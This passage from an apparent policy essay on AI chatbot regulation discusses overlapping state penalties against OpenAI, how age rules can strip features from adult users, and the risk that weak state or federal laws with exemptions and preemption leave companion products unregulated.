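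A company may also pay several times for the same conduct. OpenAI already faces Florida and the eight states that sued together, each in its own courts, as well as Texas and dozens of private plaintiffs. Separate state penalties are not necessarily duplicates, since each state is protecting its own residents. Adding a fine to damages is not always excessive either. In the earlier invented example, the company caused $60 million of harm a year and paid $3 million in damages, so a fine of up to $57 million would not make it pay more than the harm it caused. If every family had already collected in full, a $57 million fine would nearly double what the company paid, and it might withdraw a useful product. Courts should therefore account for earlier payments when setting penalties.

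Adults can lose features because of rules meant for children. Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child, and California's proposed rules would not accept a birthdate the user types in. A small company might choose the children's version for everyone, which would switch off memory by default for a widower who values it. Fear of lawsuits also pushes companies toward treating adults as children, because mistaking a child for an adult is the greater legal risk. Adults can do without retention messages, but the suicide rules are more of a problem, since an adult who wants to discuss an old attempt may get only a hotline number.

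Finally, a weak code can protect a bad design. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot laws so that they exempt key products. An exemption does limited damage if families can still sue for negligence, but much more if the same law contains a safe harbor. A weak federal law could do the most damage. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. If the final duty did not cover companions' behavior, Congress could remove the Oregon and Washington bans without replacing them. Congress could prevent this by exempting state laws that protect children from chatbots.
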